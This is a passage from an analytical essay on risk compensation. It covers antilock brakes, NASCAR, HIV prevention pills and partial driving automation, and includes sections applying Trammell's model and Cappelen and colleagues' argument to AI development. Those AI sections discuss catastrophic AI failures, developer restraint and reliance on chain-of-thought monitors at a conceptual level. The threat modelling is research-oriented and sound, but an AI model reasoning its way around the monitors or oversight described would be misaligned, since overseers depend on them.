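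Some of the shift in risk requires no change in how anyone drives. Evans, who worked at General Motors, compared seven of the company's models just before and after they got antilock brakes. On wet roads, the cars with the new brakes were 32% less likely to run into the car ahead and 30% more likely to be hit from behind. Presumably they stopped sooner than the drivers behind them expected or could match. A careful driver with antilock brakes can pass some of the risk to others just by stopping sooner, whereas Peltzman had treated extra deaths outside the car as a sign of careless driving.

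### Did people drive differently?

NHTSA directly studied whether antilock brakes change how people drive. Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues (2001), in *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.1*, measured the speed of 7,464 vehicles from bridges over Ohio highways and used their license plates to find out which had antilock brakes. Vehicles with antilock brakes averaged 69.9 mph, and those without averaged 69.5 mph. The difference was not statistically significant after the analysis adjusted for site, pavement and vehicle age.

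The study is inconsistent about that null result. A table lists a significant effect of brake type among vehicles going at least 66 mph (p = 0.003), although the text says that no such group showed one. But even if the whole 0.4 mph difference were real, it would raise speed by about half a percent, which could hardly explain a 28% rise in fatal crashes off the road.

In a second, longer experiment, *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.2*, Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues (2002) lent identical cars to 12 people for two months. For one of the months, the researchers disabled the antilock brakes and hid every sign of them. Speed, following distance and lane changes did not differ significantly between the two conditions. With only 12 drivers, the experiment could easily have missed a small change. The researchers also excluded anyone with a drunk-driving conviction,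 an important limitation because the results may not apply to drinking drivers.

Kahane and Dang describe a study by Harless and Hoffer of fatal crashes from 1993 to 1995. Drinking drivers in cars with antilock brakes had 64% more of these crashes than expected, and sober ones had 11% fewer. From 1996 to 1998, the excess among drinking drivers was gone. Harless and Hoffer suggested that drinking drivers had at first been especially bad at using the brakes.

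Antilock brakes were easy to misuse. Drivers had learned to pump the pedal on slippery roads, which keeps antilock brakes from working properly, and some took their foot off when the pedal began to vibrate. From 1995, NHTSA and the car industry taught drivers to "stomp, stay, and steer". The increase in fatal run-off-road crashes associated with antilock brakes then shrank from 28% to 9%. Risk compensation would more likely have grown as drivers learned what the brakes could do, so misuse is the likelier explanation for much of the early harm.

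Kahane and Dang say they have no convincing explanation for the remaining 9%. Some drivers may still misuse antilock brakes, which they seldom trigger. Drivers may also panic and swerve off the road because they can still steer, whereas locked wheels would have kept them going straight. On test tracks, drivers sometimes steered too sharply, but they didn't leave the road in significant numbers.

Track tests with expert drivers also overstated the engineering benefit, especially for dry roads, because ordinary drivers brake less firmly. When researchers pushed a foam car into drivers' path, only 32% braked hard enough to trigger the antilock system on a dry track, compared with 97% on a wet one.

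Fatal crashes fell by 1%, compared with a German forecast of 10 to 15% fewer severe crashes, which gives an offset ratio of 90 to 93%. Most of that offset probably came from causes other than compensation, including drivers pumping the brake pedal, barely pressing it or perhaps swerving. Drivers could do any of these without feeling safer than before.

### Feeling the brakes and making use of them

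For most private drivers, antilock brakes are nearly as hidden as airbags. A driver who rarely brakes hard will rarely feel them work. In a national survey that Mazzae and colleagues describe, 18% of drivers didn't know whether their car had antilock brakes. People who bought airbags, by contrast, often knew they had them.

An experiment by Smiley and Rochford, which Mazzae and colleagues also describe, suggests that experience with antilock brakes affects drivers' speed more than information about them does. Drivers on a closed course went faster with antilock brakes after hearing about the benefits and then practicing emergency stops for half an hour. Those who only heard the explanation did not go significantly faster than drivers with ordinary brakes. This fits the contrast between Munich's taxi drivers, who practiced every day, and Ohio's motorists, most of whom did not.

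Drivers also need a way to use the extra safety if they are to compensate for it. On a straight, dry highway, the risk of locking the wheels seldom limits speed, so better brakes give a driver little reason to go faster. They are more useful for following closely or braking late. Mannering and colleagues cite a report that taxi drivers with antilock brakes left less space in front of them. Speeds measured from a bridge would not show this, so the Ohio study does not rule out compensation in traffic, on curves or on country roads.

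Electronic stability control, which builds on antilock brakes, depends much less on the driver. It compares where the driver is steering with where the car is going, and brakes individual wheels when the two diverge, even if the driver does nothing. In early data, it reduced fatal run-off-road crashes by 36% in cars that already had antilock brakes. Antilock brakes alone had increased these crashes by 9%, so the two systems together reduced them by about 30% (1.09 × 0.64 = 0.70). Stability control protects drivers without their having to learn anything, though they could still learn to take corners faster with it.

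## Stock-car racing and the theory of full compensation

Racing drivers have more to gain from extra safety than taxi drivers, because one risky pass can decide who wins. Races are also easier to study than ordinary traffic. NASCAR, the main organization for American stock-car racing, keeps the cars similar, prescribes the safety equipment and rarely lets anyone race in the rain. Insurance Journal's *Auto Safety Backfires at NASCAR, Says Professor* (2007) quotes the economist Russell Sobel saying he could watch "the same drivers, on the same tracks" respond to safer cars.

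In *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly*, Sobel and Nesbit (2007) found strong support for offsetting behavior among stock-car drivers. *Khyaati Acharya wonders if society's drive to reduce risk actually increases risk-taking* lists their data as injuries, accidents, cautions, speed, race distance, number of cars and prize money. Sobel and Nesbit measured reckless driving by accidents and cautions. A caution is a period when officials make all drivers slow down, usually after a crash or because of debris on the track.

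*NASCAR Drivers’ Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (Building Speed, 2015) reports that, in data from 1972 to 1993, a 10% improvement in safety led to about 2% more reckless driving. If that means each accident was 10% less likely to injure someone and there were 2% more accidents, injuries would have fallen to 91.8% of their earlier level (0.90 × 1.02). That is a fall of 8.2% instead of the expected 10%, so the offset ratio would be 18%, far below the complete offset that Peltzman reported for ordinary roads.

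Drivers crashed more often, but fewer of them got hurt. Sobel called this a "win-win situation" because fans enjoy accidents. But *Rubbin' Is Racin'* (Pope and Tollison, 2010) found that a major safety rule led to more accidents and put spectators and pit crews, who service the cars during a race, at greater risk. *More Peltzman Effects in NASCAR* (Ross, 2009) notes that their data cover the introduction of the HANS device, which keeps a driver's head from snapping forward in a crash. The device protects only its wearer, so the added danger to everyone else resembles the shift in risk from car occupants to pedestrians that Peltzman predicted.

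The rule was an imperfect experiment. When NASCAR made head-and-neck restraints compulsory in October 2001, 42 of the 43 drivers in its top series already wore one regularly (The Washington Times, 2001), so the rule itself changed very little for them. NASCAR was also making other changes after a series of deaths, including that of its biggest star, Dale Earnhardt. ABC News' *Crashing Lessons From NASCAR* (2006) mentions cushioned walls and stronger seats. Drivers may have compensated for those changes, but a comparison of races before and after 2001 can't easily separate their effects from the restraint's.

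After the deaths, officials also became more willing to call a caution rather than risk a freak accident, according to Building Speed's *How Often Are There Cautions in the Last 10 Laps* (2021). Anyone using cautions to measure recklessness would therefore see an increase even if every driver behaved as before. Drivers who had just lost colleagues may also have been unusually careful for a while and then relaxed, much as Swedish drivers did after 1967, which could mislead researchers too. By 2015, only eight of the 40 or so full-time drivers had raced in the years when drivers were dying.

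Another difficulty is that a change in who is driving can easily be mistaken for a change in how they drive. In *Unraveling the Peltzman Effect*, Grabiszewski and Horenstein (2023) used data from iRacing, an online racing simulator, and found an apparent Peltzman effect only when they left driver skill out of the analysis. This can happen if weaker drivers tend to race under safer conditions, because their extra crashes then look like a response to safety. Nobody gets hurt in a simulator, so the result is not much evidence about fear of injury. Sobel and Nesbit partly addressed the skill problem by checking five long-serving drivers, including Richard Petty. These drivers also had more accidents as cars got safer, but they were getting older at the same time, which could have contributed to the increase.

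The estimated offset is much larger in Formula One. Potter (2011), in *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation*, estimated that the safety changes of 1963 to 1973 left driver casualties unchanged on average, an offset ratio of about 100%. Racing as a whole provides strong evidence that drivers compensate, but the amount seems to vary as widely between racing series as between studies of ordinary roads.

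### How a complete offset can be rational

Wilde's theory did not explain well why people would take enough extra risk to cancel a safety improvement completely. *Automobile Safety Regulation*, a chapter in a LibreTexts economics textbook, has a model in which people do this without aiming for a target level of risk.

A driver chooses an accident risk r and in return gets an amount of "driving intensity" (speed, overtaking and so on) equal to S × r, where S is how safe the car is. The driver's satisfaction is the chance of avoiding an accident times the intensity, or (1 − r) × S × r. S multiplies the whole expression, so it doesn't affect which r is best. The best r is always 50%, an unrealistically high number that makes the graphs easy to read. If S doubles, the driver doubles the intensity and the risk stays at 50%. An engineer who assumed unchanged driving would have expected the risk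 to fall to 25%.

In this model, safety improvements make fast driving less dangerous, and drivers respond by speeding up until their risk returns to its original level. With other preferences, they would speed up less and keep some of the reduction in risk.

### Trammell's model

In his 2024 essay on risk compensation, Trammell described a case in which the offset exceeds 100%, so that safety work makes a catastrophe more likely. His example is a company that develops AI. Other people do an amount S of safety work, and the company then picks a level of capability C, which covers both how powerful its system is and how widely it releases it. The chance that no catastrophe follows, which he calls survival, is

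survival = exp(−C/S)

where exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Survival is certain when C is zero, and it falls as C rises. More safety work makes it fall more slowly.

A catastrophe is worth 0 to the company. Survival is worth C + k, where k is the value of going without the technology. If k is positive, the company would rather have no AI than a catastrophe. It therefore chooses C to maximize

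exp(−C/S) × (C + k)

The derivative of this with respect to C is exp(−C/S) × [1 − (C + k)/S], which equals zero when C + k = S. So the company chooses C = S − k. If S is no greater than k, the technology is too dangerous to be worth using at all, and the company chooses C = 0. Once S exceeds k, putting S − k into the survival formula gives

survival = exp(−1 + k/S)

As S grows, k/S shrinks and survival falls toward exp(−1), or about 0.37.

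If k = 1 and S rises from 2 to 4, the company increases C from 1 to 3, and survival drops from 0.61 to 0.47. If it had left C at 1, survival would have risen to 0.78. The chance of catastrophe therefore rose by 13 percentage points instead of falling by 17, so the offset ratio is about 178%.

This happens because the company raises C until the proportional gain in the value of surviving, 1/(C + k) per unit of C, equals the proportional loss in the chance of surviving, 1/S per unit. Doubling S halves the loss, so the company has to double C + k, from 2 to 4, to halve the gain as well. Since k stays at 1, C must triple, from 1 to 3. Danger depends on C divided by S, so it rises because C has grown faster than S.

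This can happen without the company making a mistake. Its expected payoff rises from 1.21 to 1.89, so it is better off by its own standards, even though everyone is now less likely to survive. People outside the company who would give up some of the benefits for a better chance of survival have reason to object, rather like spectators at a NASCAR race.

The effect of safety work on survival depends on k. If k = 0, the company considers life without AI as bad as a catastrophe, and survival stays at 0.37 however much safety work others do, so the company compensates fully, like the textbook driver. If k is negative, the company considers life without AI even worse than a catastrophe, and safety work raises survival.

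### Racing and flying

So far C has had no upper limit. Trammell points out that this is unrealistic, because at some point even a reckless actor has nothing more to gain. The table shows what happens when k = 1 and C can't exceed 1.

| Safety work (S) | C without a limit | Survival | C with a limit of 1 | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.47 | 1 | 0.78 |
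| 10 | 9 | 0.41 | 1 | 0.90 |

With the limit, survival first falls and then recovers. Aviation seems to have followed this path. If airplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, almost nobody would fly, so almost nobody would die in a crash. Early safety improvements made flying worthwhile, which exposed more people to crashes. Later improvements made each flight safer, because there was little left to gain from flying recklessly. Trammell's examples of such gains are a slightly cheaper ticket and a few minutes saved by skipping the safety video.

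In racing, by contrast, going a little faster can greatly improve a driver's chance of winning. If fear of injury keeps drivers well below the speed they would otherwise choose, they could speed up a lot in safer cars. Trammell expects compensation to be greatest in racing, smaller in ordinary driving and smallest in flying.

The order is plausible, but NASCAR is weak support for an offset above 100%. Trammell describes the evidence for a large effect there as especially strong, but Sobel and Nesbit's figures imply an offset of only about 18%. One likely reason the offset is so small is that a crash usually ruins a driver's race even if the driver walks away. A neck restraint makes a crash less painful but doesn't help the driver win. In Trammell's model, catastrophe is the company's only reason to be careful, so safety work weakens its entire incentive for caution. Real developers also worry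 about lawsuits and lost customers, and a measure that prevents only the worst disasters wouldn't reduce those worries.

The results also depend on the formula for survival. They change under S/(C + S), which Trammell offers as another formula that gives the same results. With that formula, the company's payoff keeps rising with C whenever S exceeds k, so the company would raise C to whatever limit exists. If k = 1 and the limit is 3, the company picks C = 3 whether S is 2 or 4, and the extra safety work raises survival from 0.40 to 0.57. Safety work can then backfire only once, when it leads a company that had stayed out to go ahead. Nobody knows which formula is closer to the truth for AI. The model shows that more than full compensation can be rational, but not how likely it is.

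### Whether developers are holding back

The main reply to the essay came from a reader who argued that risk compensation requires "meaningful restraint" to begin with. If companies are already building and releasing AI about as fast as they can, there is no restraint for safety work to loosen, so its benefits aren't offset. The reader didn't think people were holding back much at the time, and thought they might never do so.

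Trammell largely accepted this about the present, but he expected it to change. If a system offered enormous benefits but also carried a serious risk of disaster, its developer would have a reason to stop far short of what was possible, and safety work could then greatly affect how far the developer went. He wrote this in 2024, when he described even the most advanced systems as neither very capable nor very dangerous. That description no longer fits, so how much developers hold back matters more now.

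Here, a company is showing restraint if it would release a stronger model, or release the same model to more people, were it sure that nothing would go wrong. A shortage of chips or good ideas doesn't count, because safety work doesn't remove it. Useful evidence would include models that a company finished but withheld for safety reasons, and what persuaded it to release them.

The same reader argued that some safety work would help even if compensation were more than complete. Developers disagree about the risks, and the one who worries least is the most likely to press ahead. Research that gives developers a shared understanding of the risks makes it less likely that one of them will worry far less than the rest.

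A variation on Trammell's model shows how much a false belief can reduce survival. Suppose the company thinks others have done twice as much safety work as they really have. It then chooses C = 2S − k. With k = 1 and S = 2, C is 3 instead of 1, and survival is 0.22 instead of 0.61. Tests that reveal the true danger would lead the company to reduce C, whereas ordinary safety work leads it to raise C.

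Trammell also recommends safety work that helps more with systems companies were going to release anyway than with those they were holding back out of fear. A legal limit on C would have a similar effect to the limit in the table. Even without one, developers take time to respond, and the world is safer in the meantime.

### The climbing argument

Safety measures might also do harm without making anyone less careful. In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet up and wants chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher but wouldn't prevent the fall, so it would be kinder to refuse and let her break a few bones now than to have her die later.

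They apply the same reasoning to AI in three steps:

1. A serious failure will happen at some point. They define this as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to go.
3. Safety measures delay the first failure until AI is more powerful.

If all three are true, and we shouldn't do what we expect will make things worse, then we shouldn't make AI safer. The argument doesn't apply to every safety measure. Sterilizing surgical instruments, for example, doesn't make them more dangerous in later years.

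Dropping the claim of certainty from the first step, which looks like the easiest step to reject, weakens the argument less than one might think. Suppose a failure today would kill 10,000 people and a failure in ten years would kill a million. Counting only those deaths, a measure that postpones the failure is worthwhile only if the chance of the later failure is below 1%. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can become so reliable. Every safeguard depends at some point on fallible people or equipment, and each further step toward perfection is harder than the last, while causing damage requires no such precision. Even if AI helped with protection as much as it added to the danger, the balance would fluctuate, and one bad period could be enough to cause the failure.

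This arithmetic assumes that the early failure ends the danger, as a broken ankle ends a climb. But an AI disaster that killed 10,000 people might not stop anyone from building more powerful systems. In that case, a world without the safety measure would suffer the early failure and could still suffer the later one.

In a similar case from Cappelen and colleagues, a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and then a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. Saving it makes the first successful attack 15 times deadlier, but 2,000 fewer people die in total. They agree that you should save the village, but they doubt that AI is so simple. Losing the village might lead people to protect the town. And if AI appears safe, it may attract more money, which would bring the final disaster closer. These are guesses about how people would respond, and the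 second is a form of risk compensation. The argument began as one about delay alone, but it now needs the same evidence about behavior as Trammell's.

Their answer to people who hope to learn from failures is less convincing. They say that if safety measures make one climb worse, they make every climb worse, so looking at many climbs changes nothing. That would follow if each climb were independent of the others. But learning means that what happens on one climb changes the next, so the reasoning about a single climb can't simply be repeated. (Learning could favor either side, because small early failures may teach people cheaply and large ones may teach them more.)

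The second step weakens if damage has a maximum. Once a fall would kill the climber, going higher makes the fall no worse, and chalk gives her more time on the rock. Cappelen and colleagues reply that damage from AI may have no such maximum, since AI could do things worse than killing everyone.

The third step fails completely for some measures. A rule that keeps developers from building stronger systems reduces how severe a failure can be. Other measures reduce the harm when a failure happens, and Cappelen and colleagues concede that handles fixed to the rock could be "a great idea" because a falling climber can grab them. A system that limits what a failed AI agent can reach would be more like a handle than chalk. Their argument is most worrying for measures that suppress small failures but not large ones, because developers may then carry on without a warning.

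### Developers and users

Both arguments concern people who decide how powerful AI becomes. A developer chooses what to build, when to release it and which other protections to keep. Users choose which tasks to give the available systems, but they can't make the models themselves more capable.

The two groups also differ in how much they stand to gain. A developer in a close race resembles a NASCAR driver, for whom a small lead can be worth a great deal. Trammell notes that compensation generally looks more worrying when several actors compete. Many users are more like airline passengers. Someone with forty invoices to process gains little from a safeguard that would make it safe to process a thousand. Other users keep finding larger jobs to hand over and may be far from their limit. People's use of coding agents is better evidence than either comparison.

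A developer's compensation can look like workload drift among its users. For example, a company might release a stronger model because it trusts its chain-of-thought monitor, and customers might then give the new model harder work.

Someone studying only those customers would classify the change as drift because the new model caused it, even though the safeguard caused it indirectly. The same could happen with human approval. In the earlier invented example, the offset ratio was only about 1.6% because a more capable model caused most of the move to harder tasks. But if the developer would have held that model back without the approval system, the whole move counts as compensation, and the ratio is 6.2%.

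## HIV prevention pills

The Munich taxi study is the only evidence discussed so far in which researchers gave people a safety measure at random and counted who came to harm. Medical researchers do this routinely. One medicine they have tested this way, pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP), raised the same worry as safer cars. People without HIV take PrEP to avoid catching the virus, usually as a daily tablet of two antiviral drugs, tenofovir and emtricitabine.

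The worry was that people on PrEP would use condoms less or have more partners. In a French survey described in *Challenges and opportunities for oral pre-exposure prophylaxis*, up to 27% of respondents said they might stop using condoms if PrEP became available, and 42% said they might use them less. Such changes could cancel some of the protection against HIV and spread gonorrhea, chlamydia and syphilis, which PrEP doesn't prevent. All four of Hedlund's conditions seem to hold, since users take the tablet every day, may feel safer because of it, often have a motive to give up condoms and can do so without anyone's permission.

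### Why a blinded trial misses the response

The iPrEx trial, published in 2010, enrolled 2,499 men who have sex with men and transgender women in six countries. Participants randomly received PrEP or a placebo and were not told which. PrEP reduced HIV infections by 44%. By November 2010, 83 people on the placebo and 48 on PrEP had caught HIV, according to *Evaluating the impact of policies recommending PrEP to subpopulations*.

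*No Evidence of Sexual Risk Compensation in the iPrEx Trial* (Marcus, Glidden and colleagues, 2013) found that participants reported having fewer partners and using condoms more than before, whether they believed they were on PrEP or on the placebo. People may not answer such questions honestly, so the researchers also looked at syphilis. The first year had 6.3 new cases for every 100 people on PrEP and 5.6 for every 100 on the placebo. By the third year, both rates were 3.9. Some of that fall may be due to the counting method, which excluded repeat infections, so the people most exposed to syphilis left the count first.

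But blinding removes most of the behavioral response. *The Context of Sexual Risk Behaviour* points out that people who don't know whether they are taking PrEP, or whether it works, are unlikely to change their behavior. After 12 weeks, 65% of iPrEx participants said they didn't know which tablet they were on, and only about a quarter thought PrEP was highly effective.

Comparing the two groups would miss the response even if it occurred. Suppose 10 in 100 people on the placebo and 5.6 in 100 on PrEP would normally catch HIV. If joining the trial led everyone to take twice as much risk, the numbers would be 20 and 11.2. The reduction would still be 44%, although people on PrEP would be worse off than if they had never joined. Comparing people with their own earlier behavior doesn't help much either, because iPrEx gave everyone monthly counseling on safer sex. *Statistical issues in trials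 of preexposure prophylaxis* concludes that neither of these standard comparisons can measure risk compensation in a placebo-controlled trial.

Marcus and colleagues tried to get around the problem by looking at which tablet people believed they were taking. People on the placebo who took more risks because they believed it was PrEP would have had no protection, so they should have caught HIV more often. Placebo recipients who believed they were on PrEP caught it at 0.8 times the rate of those who correctly believed they were on the placebo, but the margin of error ran from 0.4 to 1.8. Belief also wasn't random. Before anyone took a tablet, people who later believed they were on PrEP had reported an average of 12.8 receptive partners in three months, compared with 7.7 for those who later believed they were on the placebo.

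### PROUD

A trial's results can reflect changes in participants' behaviour if participants know what they are taking. McCormack, Dunn and colleagues (2016), in *Pre-exposure prophylaxis to prevent the acquisition of HIV-1 infection (PROUD)*, recruited 544 men who have sex with men at 13 English clinics. They randomly assigned the men to start PrEP immediately or after a year, much as a company could stagger the release of an AI safeguard. If men on PrEP took more risks because they felt protected, any resulting infections lowered PrEP's measured effectiveness.

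Three men in the immediate group caught HIV, compared with 20 in the deferred group. The yearly rates were 1.2 and 9.0 infections per 100 men, a reduction of 86% (margin of error 64 to 96%). The difference was so large that the organizers ended the deferred group's wait early. None of the three infected men in the immediate group seems to have been taking PrEP at the time. One had probably caught HIV before he started, and the other two should have run out of tablets months earlier.

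Modeling based on iPrEx suggested that taking PrEP every day reduces HIV risk by 96 to 99%. If that is the expected gain, PROUD's offset ratio was 10 to 13%, or about a third at the low end of the margin of error for PROUD's estimate. These ratios probably overstate risk compensation, because the shortfall apparently came from men who weren't taking the tablets. If the expected gain is instead the 44% reduction found in iPrEx, the offset ratio is −95%.

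The two forecasts differ so much mainly because many iPrEx participants missed their tablets. Among those with detectable drug in their bodies, the reduction in HIV risk was 92%. McCormack and colleagues suggest that people have less incentive to take a tablet that might be a placebo. Telling people they are protected can therefore lead them to take the medicine more reliably, even if some become less careful about sex.

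Some men in PROUD seemed to take more risks. After a year, 21% of the immediate group reported receptive sex without a condom with ten or more partners, compared with 12% of the deferred group. The total number of partners did not differ significantly, and about a quarter of the men who filled in the first questionnaire did not return the second. HIV infections were still 86% lower in the immediate group. To cancel that reduction, men on PrEP would have had to increase their exposure to HIV about sevenfold, on top of any increase that had already happened.

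PROUD accepted only men who had recently had sex without a condom and expected to do so again. Men who always use condoms have more caution to give up, so the trial may understate how much they would change their behavior on the pills. A similar objection to Trammell's essay is that people can take more risks only if they were holding back before.

An open trial can also make compensation look much larger than it was. In *Tenofovir to Prevent HIV Infection in Western China*, Tao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 1,914 men to take tenofovir daily, take it around the time of sex, or go without. The infection rates were 2.02, 1.73 and 2.06 per 100 person-years, so the drug made no significant difference. Missed tablets seem the most likely reason. Men in the daily group took only about 57% of their tablets, and men in either treatment group who took at least 80% were 53% less likely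 to catch HIV than untreated men, although people who take tablets reliably may be careful in other ways too. Comparing the overall result with the protection seen in PROUD, without accounting for missed tablets, would suggest that compensation had offset nearly all of the drug's benefit.

### Condom use and other infections

*Questioning risk compensation* (von Schreeb, Pedersen and colleagues, 2024) points out that researchers can no longer ethically withhold PrEP from people who seek it. Most later studies therefore follow people who chose to take it.

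*Effects of Pre-exposure Prophylaxis for the Prevention of Human Immunodeficiency Virus Infection* (Traeger, Schroeder and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 17 open studies and excluded blinded ones. In the eight studies that recorded other sexually transmitted infections (STIs), the odds of having one were 24% higher on PrEP, with a margin of error from 1% lower to 54% higher. The odds of rectal chlamydia, which is more closely tied to sex without condoms, were 59% higher. Studies that finished in 2016 or later found a larger increase in the odds of any STI, 47%, perhaps because people became less cautious as they learned how well PrEP works.

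None of the studies found a significant rise in the share of men who ever had sex without a condom, but several found that men had sex without one more often or with more partners. Many of these men already went without condoms sometimes, so a yes-or-no question would not detect most of the change.

Researchers disagree about whether PrEP caused the extra infections. Von Schreeb and colleagues compared 1,326 people in the Copenhagen region before and after they started PrEP. PrEP users have regular check-ups, and the number of tests roughly tripled. More testing finds more infections, especially in the throat and rectum, where they often cause no symptoms. The table shows the infection rate on PrEP divided by the rate before starting, calculated in three ways.

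| Infection | Simple comparison | Adjusted for age and testing | Adjusted, without the six months before PrEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the three | 2.15 | 1.35 | 1.91 |
| Chlamydia | 2.25 | 1.23 | 1.64 |
| Gonorrhea | 2.21 | 1.24 | 1.79 |
| Syphilis | 2.46 | 1.15 | 1.83 |

The adjustment for testing may be too large. People often get tested because they have taken a risk, so removing the effect of testing also removes some of the effect of behavior. Genital gonorrhea is more likely than the rectal or throat kind to cause symptoms, so extra check-ups shouldn't reveal many more cases of it. Yet the adjustment turned a 66% increase in its rate on PrEP into a 34% decrease, which is hard to believe.

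The main evidence against risk compensation is that infections began to rise 10 to 20 weeks before people started PrEP, which suggests that they sought it during a risky period of their lives, such as after a breakup. But a recent STI is one way to qualify for PrEP in Denmark, so the months before starting it would contain extra infections even if nobody's behavior had changed. Leaving out those months raises the estimated increase from 35% to 91%, and von Schreeb and colleagues think the true figure is in between. They conclude that the increase does not indicate risk compensation, but they define the term as a complete offset, which is really risk homeostasis. Their data don't rule out a partial offset.

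McManus, Grulich and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of Trends in Rates of Sexually Transmitted Infections*, saw a similar pattern among 2,404 men in New South Wales, Australia. The share testing positive for an STI rose by 8% a quarter before PrEP and then leveled off. Comparing only the averages before and on PrEP would show a 17% increase. But men who join at a risky time might have taken fewer risks later even without PrEP, so the leveling off could hide some risk compensation. When the researchers left out the 90 days around enrollment, they no longer found a clear change in the trend, and rectal gonorrhea jumped by 46% when men started PrEP.

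Testing everyone on the same schedule removes some of this uncertainty. Mesner, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *HIV Pre-exposure Prophylaxis Does Not Increase Gonorrhea and Chlamydia Incidence*, followed 397 young Black and Hispanic men in Los Angeles and tested them every six months, whether or not they took PrEP. When men were on PrEP, they had sex without condoms with about 2.5 more partners over the next six months. They caught gonorrhea or chlamydia 25% less often, with a margin of error from 55% less to 27% more. Mesner and colleagues suggest that routine testing outside the study, which was more common on PrEP, offset the added risk. The study could also have missed some infections because of this outside testing, since a clinic might find and cure one between study visits.

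Studies of women have found little sign of compensation. *Oral preexposure prophylaxis use and the risk of bacterial sexually transmitted infections* (Mukasa, Kinuthia and colleagues, 2026) followed 650 Kenyan women and tested stored urine samples after the study ended, so the results didn't depend on who went to a clinic. Over a year, 19.2% of those who started PrEP had gonorrhea or chlamydia, compared with 18.9% of those who declined it. But the women chose whether to take PrEP, and those who accepted may have been more cautious.

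Sex workers have an unusually strong motive to use condoms less once they are on PrEP, because they can charge more for sex without one. *Effect of pre-exposure prophylaxis on risky sexual behaviour of female sex workers* (Toh, Lépine and colleagues, 2025) randomly chose which women in Senegal health workers would refer for PrEP first. The women referred first were 11 percentage points more likely to report using condoms with all of their last three clients. The final analysis included only 308 of the 500 women, and women who have just spoken to health workers about HIV may exaggerate their condom use. If their answers are true, referral increased condom use instead of offsetting PrEP's protection, possibly because PrEP brings people into contact with clinics that offer free condoms and advice.

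### A cost in other diseases

PROUD's figures allow a rough comparison of PrEP's benefit and possible harm. For every 100 men, PrEP prevented about 8 HIV infections a year. Clinics found another STI in 57% of the immediate group and 50% of the deferred group, or about 7 more men in every 100. Some of that difference came from extra testing. After McCormack and colleagues adjusted for this, the odds of an STI were only 7% higher in the immediate group, with a margin of error from 22% lower to 46% higher.

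Suppose, though, that riskier sex caused all 7 cases. Antibiotics usually cure these infections, while HIV requires lifelong treatment. If one HIV infection is ten times as bad as one of these cases, the added harm cancels about 9% of the benefit. The factor of ten is invented, and a higher one would make that percentage smaller.

The offset ratio can't be calculated for gonorrhea alone. Nobody expected PrEP to reduce gonorrhea, so the expected gain is zero and the formula would divide by zero. A study would miss any increase in gonorrhea if it counted only HIV, and could make PrEP look harmful overall if it counted only gonorrhea.

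Sexually transmitted infections are also unevenly spread among PrEP users. In a Vienna study, *Recurrence of sexually transmitted infections is commonly found in a subpopulation*, 18% of users had 68% of the infections. People who don't take PrEP may change their behaviour because of it too. *Sexual behaviour and STIs among MSM living with HIV* reports that about a quarter of French men with HIV who used condoms inconsistently gave a partner's use of PrEP as the reason.

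A trial like PROUD would miss much of this wider response because men in both groups may have partners on PrEP, but infection figures for a whole region include that response. McManus and colleagues cite a 32% fall in recent HIV infections among men who have sex with men in New South Wales after a rapid 12-month expansion of PrEP, although wider treatment of people with HIV probably contributed.

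## Driver attention under partial automation

PrEP protects only people who keep taking it, and missed tablets seem to have removed most of the benefit in some trials. Many newer cars also depend on their users to keep up a protective habit, because their partial automation needs the driver to watch the road and take over when something goes wrong. Partial automation combines adaptive cruise control (ACC), which holds a chosen speed and slows down to keep its distance from vehicles ahead, with lane centering, which steers the car. Volvo's Pilot Assist and Tesla's Autopilot both work this way.

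The driver's attention is the safeguard here, and it matters most in situations the car can't handle. On an ordinary highway the car may go a long way without needing help, so a driver who looks at a phone usually comes to no harm. People also step in less often when AI agents do complex tasks, but they can often tell beforehand which tasks are complex, whereas a driver can meet a difficult situation in the middle of an easy drive and must already be watching. In an experiment by Schwarz and colleagues, drivers took up other activities while the system was on and then failed to recover when it broke down, although they had been told to stay alert for such a failure. *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) describes this experiment and presents a separate study of how drivers' attention changes with practice.

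### The first month with Pilot Assist

That study grew out of a smaller one by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. For *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (2021), Reagan, Teoh and colleagues lent Volvos to ten volunteers for four weeks and filmed them. They measured how often drivers handled electronics or took both hands off the wheel, which Pilot Assist allows only briefly. As the weeks passed, drivers did each of these more often with Pilot Assist on than when driving manually. With adaptive cruise control (ACC) alone, they were no more disengaged than in manual driving.

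The study's best-known figure is that drivers became 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as at the beginning. It comes from a correction to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), made after the researchers recoded their video. The correction seems to have mixed up two comparisons, because in the 2024 paper the odds are 17 times those of manual driving and about 10 times those of the first two weeks. Hands-off driving was also rare. It rose from 0.5% to 6.2% of the time with Pilot Assist on, but the analysis had only about an hour of Pilot Assist driving from the last two weeks, so the hands-off time in that period was less than four minutes for all ten drivers combined.

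The 2024 study added 19 drivers and counted eating, grooming and reaching for things as well as using electronics. Group A is the original ten drivers. Groups B and C drove the same cars after software updates. The table shows the percentage of highway driving time that drivers spent using their eyes and hands for something other than driving.

| Group | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 |
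|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.7% | 18.8% | 12.1% | 16.8% |
| B | 7.4% | 24.7% | 12.8% | 9.6% |
| C | 31.8% | 33.7% | 15.2% | 18.7% |

Drivers in groups A and B were at first less distracted with the system on than with it off, perhaps because they were monitoring an unfamiliar system. Their distraction with the system on then more than tripled. Group A also became more distracted in manual driving, so some of its increase may have come from getting used to the car.

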